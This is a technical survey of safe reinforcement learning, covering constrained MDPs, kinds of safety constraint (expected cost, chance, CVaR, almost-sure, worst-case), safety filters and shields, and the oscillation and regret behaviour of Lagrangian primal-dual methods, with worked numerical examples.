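# Safe Reinforcement Learning with Formal Constraint Guarantees

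## Reinforcement learning, safety and the origins of the field

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent tries an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well, without being shown the right one. Engineers have applied RL to board games, driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare. In some of these areas, a single bad outcome can matter more than a good average.

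*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward where it also matters to perform acceptably or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are quite different demands. A robot that crashes a thousand times in training and never afterwards is safe only in deployment. Researchers in the formal branch of the field want a proof, from stated assumptions about the world, that the safety constraints hold, not just a low crash count in either phase.

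### States, policies and return

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov property requires that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a car driving straight at a wall, distance and speed together are therefore enough to define the state. Distance alone is not enough, because two cars 10 metres from the wall, one travelling at 5 metres per second and the other at 15, will be in different places a second later.

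A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away for less than a thirty-thousandth. That does little harm when the reward is a score or a factory's yield. It is awkward for disasters, because a crash a hundred steps ahead all but vanishes from the sum.

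The main tool for finding good policies in a known MDP is dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem backwards from its end. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* notes that Richard Bellman studied it systematically. An RL agent usually lacks the transition rule, so it has to explore. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best.

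### Why trial and error conflicts with safety

Random exploration does not take danger into account. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ε-greedy and similar methods always carry some chance of a damaging step. García and Fernández go further and claim that an agent without outside knowledge cannot avoid bad states in a high-risk environment, since it has to visit a state before it can label it as bad. One of their examples is a helicopter learning to hover, which cannot recover from a crash on its own, so learning from a crash means losing the helicopter.

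When training ends, the agent switches to its best-known actions, which removes the deliberate randomness but little else. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that even then the agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Part of the problem is the objective, because a policy that is optimal on average may still do very badly in rare cases.

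Attaching a large negative reward to the bad states generally makes the best policy avoid them, but the designer still does not know how likely it is to enter one, as Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot one extra unit of reward per trip but ends in a crash once in a thousand trips. A crash penalty of 500 lowers the average reward by half a unit per trip, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A penalty of 2,000 lowers it by two units, so the best policy takes the longer route. To choose a penalty that yields a given crash rate, the designer would have to know the crash probabilities beforehand, and if those were known there would be less need to learn. Geibel and Wysotzki also think it inappropriate in principle to measure human lives on the same scale as a chemical plant's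 yield, in their example of a plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold.

### Allowed now, and safe

The car in the example is x metres from the wall and moves towards it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The constraint is that the car must not hit the wall, so x must never fall below zero. The allowed set contains every state that currently satisfies the constraint. It includes a car one metre from the wall at 30 m/s, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time.

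Braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds and v²/10 metres. The car can therefore stay clear of the wall exactly when

v² ≤ 10x.

At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres, and at 20 m/s it needs 40. The condition is exact because full braking keeps the margin 10x − v² constant, since both terms fall at a rate of 10v, while gentler braking or accelerating shrinks it. A car can therefore stop at or before the wall if its margin is zero or more, but not if its margin is negative. For instance, at 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, the margin is −20, and a driver who brakes as hard as possible still hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

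Control theorists call a set of states controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) define a safe set as a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. The states with v² ≤ 10x form the car's largest safe set. Smaller safe sets, such as the set of states in which the car is parked, are of little use because a car kept in that set can never move.

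An action that violates no constraint now can make a later violation unavoidable, a problem that appears under several names. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which connects control engineering with generative AI, describes it as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* uses its title term for states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall, that would need 77 metres to stop with the assumed brakes. LaValle adds that for more general systems, there is no practical way to tell accurately whether a collision is inevitable from a given state.

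A state can yield a high reward even when damage has become unavoidable. Hans and colleagues simulated a simple gas turbine in which more fuel brings more power but also a "humming" that can damage the machine. At each step the humming is roughly multiplied by twice the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.05 per step. Any reward below −1 counts as damage. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2, the reward is about 3.1, far above the 1.17 that the optimal policy averages, so an agent that judged safety by its current reward would seek out this state. Yet even if the operator then cuts fuel as fast as possible, the humming climbs to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4, and on the fourth step the reward falls to about −3.1.

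A safety filter uses this distinction to check each action that the task policy (the learned rule for maximizing reward) proposes, and replaces those that would take the system out of the safe set. For the car, the filter passes any pedal command that will keep v² ≤ 10x true and otherwise brakes fully. Hsu and colleagues state that a filter built on the largest safe set changes only actions that would leave the set, and that an agent using it can still reach the best performance the constraint permits. Engineers could then design the filter without knowing the task, and let an ordinary learning algorithm explore freely behind it. However, Hsu and colleagues also state that nobody can compute this ideal filter for most robots of practical interest.

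### Risk and constraints before deep learning

Work on risk in MDPs is much older than work on filters for learning agents. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected return with its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker with a fixed attitude to risk would accept in place of the gamble. To a first approximation, this adjusts the average return by a multiple of its variance. Later risk measures for RL continue this line. However, variance is a doubtful measure of danger. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that reaches the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that reaches the goal as fast as possible, because a policy that fails reliably has little variation in its return.

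*Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) ranks policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example, in which one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but 44 + 2γ at worst, while another earns 310 + 2γ every time. The usual criterion, expected return, selects the first policy, although its average is only one unit higher. Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, selects the second. It stores an estimate of the return for each state and action, and updates can only lower that estimate, so a single bad experience can lower it permanently.

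The worst-case criterion makes agents pessimistic. When Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 on a simulated cliff walk with random slips, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also judged the criterion too restrictive in most cases. Worst-case assumptions are still used in reachability analysis and in many shields, whose designers treat wind or other traffic as an opponent. Reachability analysis grew out of the pursuit games that Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation alongside Bellman in the 1950s and 1960s.

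Operations researchers instead treated reward and harm separately. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the controller maximises expected total reward while keeping other expected totals, such as harm, within fixed limits. The designer can set a limit directly instead of guessing a penalty that might produce it. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) is an example of the mathematical work on CMDPs, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book gave the subject a unified treatment.

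In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) applied this idea to learning agents, defining risk as the probability that a policy ever enters a fatal state. Geibel's later paper with Wysotzki expresses this risk as an undiscounted cost that is 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost then equals the probability of reaching an error state, however late that happens, so keeping the risk below a threshold becomes a CMDP constraint.

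Geibel and Wysotzki applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where random inflows could push the tank level or the concentrations out of bounds. Their algorithm maximises a weighted mix of value and risk, and raises the weight on value until the risk passes the threshold. It is a heuristic, and they could not guarantee that it converges in continuous state spaces. García and Fernández also object that the agent has to enter error states repeatedly during training to estimate the risk. Even so, the formulation lasted, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often model safe RL as a CMDP.

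### The 2015 classification and what came after it

By 2015 there was enough of this work for García and Fernández to sort it into two branches. The first changes the objective to the worst case, a risk-adjusted return, or a return under constraints. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge (a good starting point, demonstrations, a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk that guides its actions. The branches overlap because changing the objective also changes what the agent explores. García and Fernández had reservations about constrained objectives, writing that thresholds are hard to choose and that the methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

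Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel developed an early form of provably safe exploration by restricting the agent to policies that can return to the starting state with a chosen probability. Hans and colleagues combined an estimate of each action's danger with a backup policy that leads a turbine from a critical state back to a safe one. In their two experiments, the agent explored most of the safely reachable states without causing damage. Backup policies later became central to predictive safety filters.

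Researchers in control theory and formal methods began contributing to safe RL in about 2014. Control engineers had long been able to prove that a system stays within an invariant set, but RL lacked guarantees both that constraints hold and that the controlled system is stable, as Kushwaha and Biron (2025) write in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. Control barrier functions, which Peter Wieland and colleagues introduced and Aaron Ames and colleagues refined, came to RL from these fields, along with reachability analysis and predictive filters. Kushwaha and Biron also find that since 2017, work on barrier functions and on Lyapunov functions, the classical certificates of stability, has moved decisively towards methods that need no model of the dynamics. These methods apply to more systems, but their certificates are harder to validate.

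Safe reinforcement learning took the idea of runtime enforcement from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In runtime enforcement, a monitor corrects a system's outputs while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues trace the idea to the supervisory control theory of 1987 and to a 2015 paper on shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents, with the safety requirement written in temporal logic. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme built on a theorem prover.

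Shields and filters only partly fit García and Fernández's second branch, because they remain active after training ends. But they support its central premise that safe exploration needs outside knowledge. For a shield, that knowledge is a model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to this model, so if the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

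## What a safety constraint can promise

A safety proof depends on the model and on how the designer words the constraint, and constraints that sound alike can permit very different behaviour. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations, which differ mainly in whether they limit an average, a probability or every outcome.

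The cost at step t, c_t, is never negative, and C is the total cost of an episode. In many benchmarks, c_t is 1 when the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so C is the number of violations.

### The main kinds of constraint

The most common constraint caps the **expected cumulative cost** at a budget d:

E[C] ≤ d

A standard CMDP requires the average total cost per episode to be at most d. This constraint is popular partly because cost adds up in the same way as reward, so methods for one carry over to the other. Since the limit applies only to the average over episodes, the cost of a single episode can be far above d.

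A **per-step limit** applies at each moment instead of to the total:

E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every step t

The threshold ξ_t can change with time, as a speed limit does along a road. This version still limits an average. A stricter version requires c_t ≤ ξ_t with probability 1.

A **chance constraint** over a whole trajectory limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any point:

P(the state is unsafe at some step of the episode) ≤ δ

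Engineers also use the form P(C > d) ≤ δ, which limits how often an episode goes over budget.

**Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and the constraint keeps it within the budget:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α } ≤ d

One value of ν that attains the minimum is the value-at-risk, the lowest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst episodes.

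**Almost-sure satisfaction** requires P(C ≤ d) = 1, so that episodes over budget have probability zero.

**Worst-case satisfaction** requires the state to stay in the allowed set for every sequence of disturbances from a bounded set W. The next state is f(s_t, a_t, w_t), where w_t is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The definition assigns no probabilities to the disturbances.

### Two policies under six constraints

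Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 violations, as in the experiments on Safety Gymnasium (a suite of simulated robot tasks) described below. Policy A commits no violations in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Policy B commits exactly 25 violations in every episode. Both average 25 violations per episode. The table assumes that violations are spread evenly over the steps of an episode.

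| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 25 | Meets it (25) | Meets it (25) |
| Expected violations per step of at most 0.025 | Meets it (0.025) | Meets it (0.025) |
| Any violation in at most 5% of episodes | Fails (10%) | Fails (100%) |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of at most 25 | Fails (250) | Meets it (25) |
| Total of at most 25 almost surely | Fails | Meets it |
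| No violation under any disturbance in W | Fails | Fails |

If each violation is a crash, A is the better policy, because nine in ten of its episodes have no crash. If each violation is a little wear on a gearbox that can take 25 units per episode, B is better. The expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between them. The chance constraint does not measure severity. If A's bad episodes contained 1,000 violations instead of 250, its chance of a violation would still be 10%, while its CVaR would rise to 1,000.

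Trained agents do behave like policy A. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 25. In every combination of algorithm and task they report, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, but constrained policy optimization averaged 19 on the easiest task, and its worst tenth still averaged 139.

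In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car with a cost budget of 25 per episode. When they constrained the average cost, it came to 24.4, but the car went over budget in 36% of episodes. On this task, at least, most of these overruns could be avoided with little loss of return. Penalizing only the cost above the budget reduced them to 9% of episodes and lowered the average cost to 11.0, while return fell from 34.0 to 33.3.

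### Which constraints imply which

For the same budget d, several of these constraints form a chain:

- Worst-case satisfaction implies almost-sure satisfaction, provided that real disturbances never leave W.
- Almost-sure satisfaction implies the CVaR constraint, because an average of costs that are all at most d is itself at most d.
- The CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the worst episodes cost at least as much as the average one.
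- The CVaR constraint also implies P(C > d) ≤ α. If more than a fraction α of episodes went over budget, the worst α would all be over budget, and so would their mean.

The last implication helps explain why finance often uses CVaR as a tractable, conservative substitute for value-at-risk, a practice that Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

Expected cost and chance constraints do not imply each other in general. Policy A meets the expected cost constraint but fails the chance constraint. A policy with 1,000 violations in each of 4% of its episodes meets a 5% chance constraint but averages 40 violations per episode, which is too many for the expected cost constraint. A very small budget does guarantee a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. For example, a budget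 of 0.05 guarantees a 5% chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. If failures come in bursts of 250 violations, a policy meets the budget of 0.05 only when it fails in at most one episode in 5,000, although the chance constraint would allow one in 20.

Designers accept this loss because chance constraints are hard to handle directly. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that the set of acceptable policies is generally not convex, and that a small error in the model can move enough probability across the threshold to make an acceptable policy unacceptable.

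Chance constraints also create an incentive to fail on purpose when failing lowers the cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with two actions. One always fails and has zero cost, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the lowest-cost policy chooses the second action only half the time and fails on purpose otherwise. Always choosing the second action would double both the success rate and the cost. Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by counting only the cost of safe trajectories, on the grounds that the battery a quadcopter saves doesn't matter if it crashes. For a simulated delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time, this lowered the average cost of successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

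A guarantee may also involve a second probability, over the randomness in the learning process. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during learning meets an expected-cost constraint. A 99% guarantee of this kind does not mean that 99% of episodes stay within budget, and policy A could satisfy the guarantee.

### Small risks over long runs

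A risk of 0.1% per step sounds low. If it applies at every step whatever happened before, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Keeping the chance of a violation over the whole episode below 5% would require a risk per step of about one in 19,500. A designer therefore has to divide the episode's allowed risk among its steps, and the allowed risk per step is smaller in longer episodes.

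If a system has a fixed probability p > 0 of failing at each step, its probability of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so it is certain to fail eventually. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore uses the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, since unbounded disturbances can make an infinite-horizon guarantee impossible. Gaussian noise, the standard example, has no largest value, so if it acts directly on the state at every step, it will eventually push the system out of a bounded safe set.

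A system can survive forever with positive probability if its risk at each step shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value at each step, the risks add up to 10%, so the system survives forever with probability at least 90%. In practice, this happens when the system can settle in a region that no disturbance can push it out of.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that such a region is necessary when the dynamics are known and continuous, the allowed set is closed and bounded, and the disturbances are independent draws that can fall anywhere in a known bounded set. Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the allowed set contains a robust invariant set, which the system never leaves under any disturbance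 in the bounded set. An infinite-horizon probability guarantee therefore requires a worst-case guarantee on some part of the allowed set. Wu and colleagues use this result to first compute a robust invariant set, and then use sampled disturbances to certify that the system reaches it safely with high enough probability.

### What discounting hides

RL algorithms usually discount future costs just as they discount future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so roughly 150 violations around that point count as much as one at the start.

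Designers who set limits as plain counts of violations therefore have to convert them into discounted budgets. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a limit of one dangerous action in ten steps into a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, assuming that dangerous actions are spread evenly over time. Optimisation does not enforce that assumption. Over 1,000 steps, a policy that commits no violations for the first 230 and then one at each of the remaining 770 has a discounted cost of about 9.9. This is within the budget, although the original limit allowed only 100 violations.

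*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) discounts costs in its CVaR problem because early costs matter more in financial and marketing applications. It drops discounting for chance constraints because in engineering a future threat is often as important as a present one.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A constraint on the total cost of an episode is hard for an agent to handle if it acts only on its current state. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 permitted violations should drive more carefully than one that has used none, but if both are in the same place, the policy picks the same action. State augmentation solves this by adding the cost incurred so far to the state.

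In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues add a variable z for the remaining budget, with

z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

Without discounting (γ = 1), the update subtracts each cost as it occurs. Since costs are never negative, a negative budget stays negative, and the episode stays within budget exactly when z_t ≥ 0 at every step. This turns a constraint on the whole trajectory into a constraint on the state. The distinction between allowed and safe states applies here too. A robot with one permitted violation left and hazards on all sides is in an allowed state, because z ≥ 0, but it may have no way to keep z from falling below zero.

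Sauté RL then replaces the task cost with an infinite penalty whenever z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this new problem, if its expected cost is finite, is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. A learning algorithm needs a finite penalty, so the theorem holds only approximately in practice. In their double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but penalties of 10,000 and more increased it again. They attribute this increase to numerical problems.

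On a pendulum task, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within budget in the test episodes, while the methods that constrained average cost did not always do so. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes still went over budget. Sauté also does not prevent violations during training.

Because the budget is now an input, the user can change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on random budgets between 5 and 100 and then ran them at chosen values. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the same idea but found that tracking the budget without discounting worked much better. One likely reason is that dividing by γ at each step inflates the tracked budget. At γ = 0.99, an untouched budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 by step 500, and the agent must learn to act sensibly over that range.

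Knowing the remaining budget does not help an agent that cannot find a good way to stay within it. Tetteh and Fleming tested budget tracking and three other kinds of stricter constraint on navigation among dense hazards. Stronger penalties drove the return towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. On simulated running tasks, where safe episodes could also earn high returns, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget.

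### Choosing a constraint

A limit on expected cost suits harm that is reversible and adds up, such as energy use, wear or an office that is sometimes too warm. It suits crashes poorly unless the budget is small enough to act as a chance constraint. Per-step limits suit quantities that have a threshold at every moment, such as speed or motor torque. Methods that must be safe during training usually use the almost-sure form of these limits.

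When some risk is unavoidable, a chance constraint suits a clear failure that is equally bad however it happens, such as a collision. CVaR is better when the size of the loss varies and large losses matter most, as in finance.

Almost-sure constraints suit cases where even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable, and Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing an aircraft. These constraints can be met only if some policy never fails despite the randomness. Worst-case constraints suit systems whose disturbances an engineer can bound with confidence. The guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too small, and there may be no safe set if it is too large.

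Stricter constraints usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, but they can simplify the design. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows that an algorithm can identify the acceptable policies without knowing the reward when the constraint must hold almost surely. An expected budget is harder to separate from the reward, because whether one risky action is acceptable depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere.

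## Constrained Markov decision processes

An expected budget applies to all of an agent's choices together, so the best action in a state no longer depends on that state alone. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that dynamic programming can therefore fail in a CMDP, because it picks the best action state by state. They add that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary finite MDP.

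If V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π, and d is the budget, a CMDP poses the problem

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

### Occupancy measures

When the model is known and finite, a solver can find the exact optimum by searching over how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of searching over policies. The occupancy measure q_h(s, a) of a policy is the probability that, at step h of an episode, the agent is in state s and takes action a. Expected reward and cost are then weighted sums:

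V_r = Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a) and V_c = Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a)

Only some sets of numbers are possible occupancy measures. They cannot be negative, and at the first step they must match the distribution of starting states. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having just moved there:

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′)

Reward, cost and these conditions are all linear in q, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution q gives a policy that takes action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b).

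Suppose a problem has one state and one decision per episode. Choosing "fast" gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, choosing "slow" gives a reward of 4 at no cost, and the budget for expected cost is 0.25. If q is the probability of choosing fast, the linear program is to maximise 10q + 4(1 − q) subject to 0 ≤ q ≤ 0.25. Expected reward increases with q, so the optimum is q = 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. No deterministic policy does as well, since always choosing fast exceeds the budget and always choosing slow gives only 4. With a single constraint, an optimal policy never has to mix more than two deterministic policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) uses this property for long-run average rewards.

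The same mix can produce very different episodes. Suppose an episode has 1,000 such decisions and a budget of 250. An agent that draws at random before every decision will have a total cost of about 250 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 14. An agent that draws once at the start and keeps the result will have a cost of 1,000 in a quarter of its episodes and zero in the rest. Both agents have the same occupancy measure, so both are optimal.

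### The Lagrangian and the Slater margin

Methods for larger problems usually replace the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising this Lagrangian is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc, so any standard RL algorithm works. This is the penalty method again, except that the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ.

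For every λ, the maximum of L over policies is at least the constrained optimum, because a policy within budget is never penalised. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this maximum as low as possible. Strong duality holds when the lowest maximum equals the constrained optimum. In the example,

L = 4 + 0.25λ + (6 − λ)q

If λ is below 6, always choosing fast is best and gives L = 10 − 0.75λ. Above 6, always choosing slow is best and gives L = 4 + 0.25λ. The maximum of L is lowest at λ = 6, where both expressions equal 5.5, the same value as in the linear program.

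Strong duality holds even though V_r and V_c are not concave in the policy's action probabilities. This is because both are linear in the occupancy measure, and the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for a general class of policies, but only an approximate version for sufficiently flexible parametrised policies, such as neural networks.

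Strong duality can also fail when the policy must be robust to uncertain transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the primal and dual optima differ, though the gap vanishes when the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value. The probabilities that are worst for reward may not be the worst for cost, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both.

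Most proofs for Lagrangian methods also require some policy to stay strictly under budget. The Slater margin ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can do so:

ζ = max over π of (d − V_c(π))

In the example it is 0.25, from always slow. The margin limits how large the multiplier can get. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above the constrained optimum V_r(π*). The policy with the most slack, π_safe, has a Lagrangian of V_r(π_safe) + λ*ζ. Therefore

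λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_safe)) / ζ

In the example, this bound is (5.5 − 4)/0.25 = 6, which is exactly the multiplier's value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the bound is at most H/ζ. The multiplier also gives the rate at which reward falls as the budget is tightened, so lowering the budget from 0.25 to 0.24 reduces the reward by 0.06. When even the safest policy barely fits the budget, a small cut in the budget can therefore reduce the reward sharply.

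### Why primal-dual learning oscillates

At λ = 6, fast and slow tie, so every value of q maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that always chooses fast. The right multiplier therefore does not identify the right mix in this example, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that strong duality seems to make constrained RL little harder than ordinary RL, since only the multipliers remain to be found.

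Primal-dual algorithms update the policy and the multiplier in turn. With step size η, the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d))

Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the agent always takes the better action at the current λ, choosing slow in a tie. A fast episode raises λ by 0.075 and a slow one lowers it by 0.025. The agent chooses fast for the first 80 episodes, until λ reaches 6. After that, one episode in four is fast. The long-run average cost equals the budget, but the agent never uses the optimal mix, and each fast episode costs four times the budget.

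Changing the policy gradually does not help. If q follows the gradient of the Lagrangian in continuous time, then

dq/dt = 6 − λ and dλ/dt = η(q − 0.25)

These are the equations of a frictionless spring. While q stays between 0 and 1, the pair (q, λ) circles around the solution (0.25, 6) without getting any closer.

### Error cancellation

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the optimal policy, and by its total constraint violation. Proofs for Lagrangian methods have usually bounded the signed sum of V_c(π_k) − d, in which an episode under budget offsets one over budget. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellation".

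Suppose an agent alternates between a policy that is fast half the time and one that is always slow. Their expected costs of 0.5 and 0 average to the limit d = 0.25, so the signed violation is zero over each pair of episodes. The regret is also zero, because the expected rewards of 7 and 4 average to the optimal 5.5. Yet the agent violates the constraint in half of the episodes. A stricter measure adds up only the positive parts, max(0, V_c(π_k) − d), and grows by 0.25 with every pair.

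As long as the multiplier never hits zero after the start, it equals η times the cumulative signed violation. In the oscillating run, the multiplier stays near 6, so the cumulative signed violation stays near 60 however long the run lasts. The sum of positive parts, however, reaches 1,920 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing at the same rate.

Efroni and colleagues bounded the stricter measure for a method that solves a linear program before every episode. The method plans with the lowest costs consistent with the data, so that it never rules out the optimal policy by mistake, and its total violation grows at most in proportion to √K. For their Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether a better guarantee was possible.

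Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave a positive answer for finite CMDPs in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They add τ times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) and τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian. These terms break the tie and damp the oscillation, but they also shift the solution. In the example, the multiplier now settles where q = 0.25 + τλ, so the agent is fast 31% of the time at τ = 0.01 and 25.6% at τ = 0.001. Their algorithm therefore needs a small τ, which weakens the damping.

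The proven bound on total violation is of order K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. At that rate, halving the average violation per episode takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues found that the algorithm did much better than this bound in simulations with five states and five actions, using settings chosen by experiment. The unregularised version kept violating the constraint, and changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but not smaller.

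*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already achieved a rate of √K on the stricter measure, but its method required more computation.

Even the stricter measure depends on when the algorithm makes its random choices. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) removes cancellation by drawing a policy at random for each episode instead of running several in rotation. In the example, the cycle of one fast and three slow episodes becomes a 25% chance of a fast episode each time. The measured violation drops to zero, but a quarter of the episodes still have a cost of 1.

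A similar problem affects algorithms that return a random mixture of all the policies they tried, such as the one in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025). Their guarantee covers the average over the random draw, so a user who draws one policy from the oscillating run and deploys it permanently has about a one-in-four chance of getting "always fast". Averaging the occupancy measures would give a single policy that is fast 25% of the time, but doing so is impractical when there are too many states to list.

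### The price of zero violation in the final policy

How much data a learner needs depends on whether its final policy may exceed the budget slightly. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward must be within ε of the optimum and its cost at most d + ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward requirement is the same but the cost must be at most d. For S states, A actions and H steps, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that the following numbers of episodes are enough, up to constants and logarithms:

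| Requirement | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained MDPs, so a constraint that tolerates small violations adds almost nothing to the data requirement. The strict figure is (H/ζ)² times larger, where H is the maximum possible cost and ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under budget. If that margin is a tenth of H, the strict figure is 100 times larger, and if it is a hundredth, the strict figure is 10,000 times larger.

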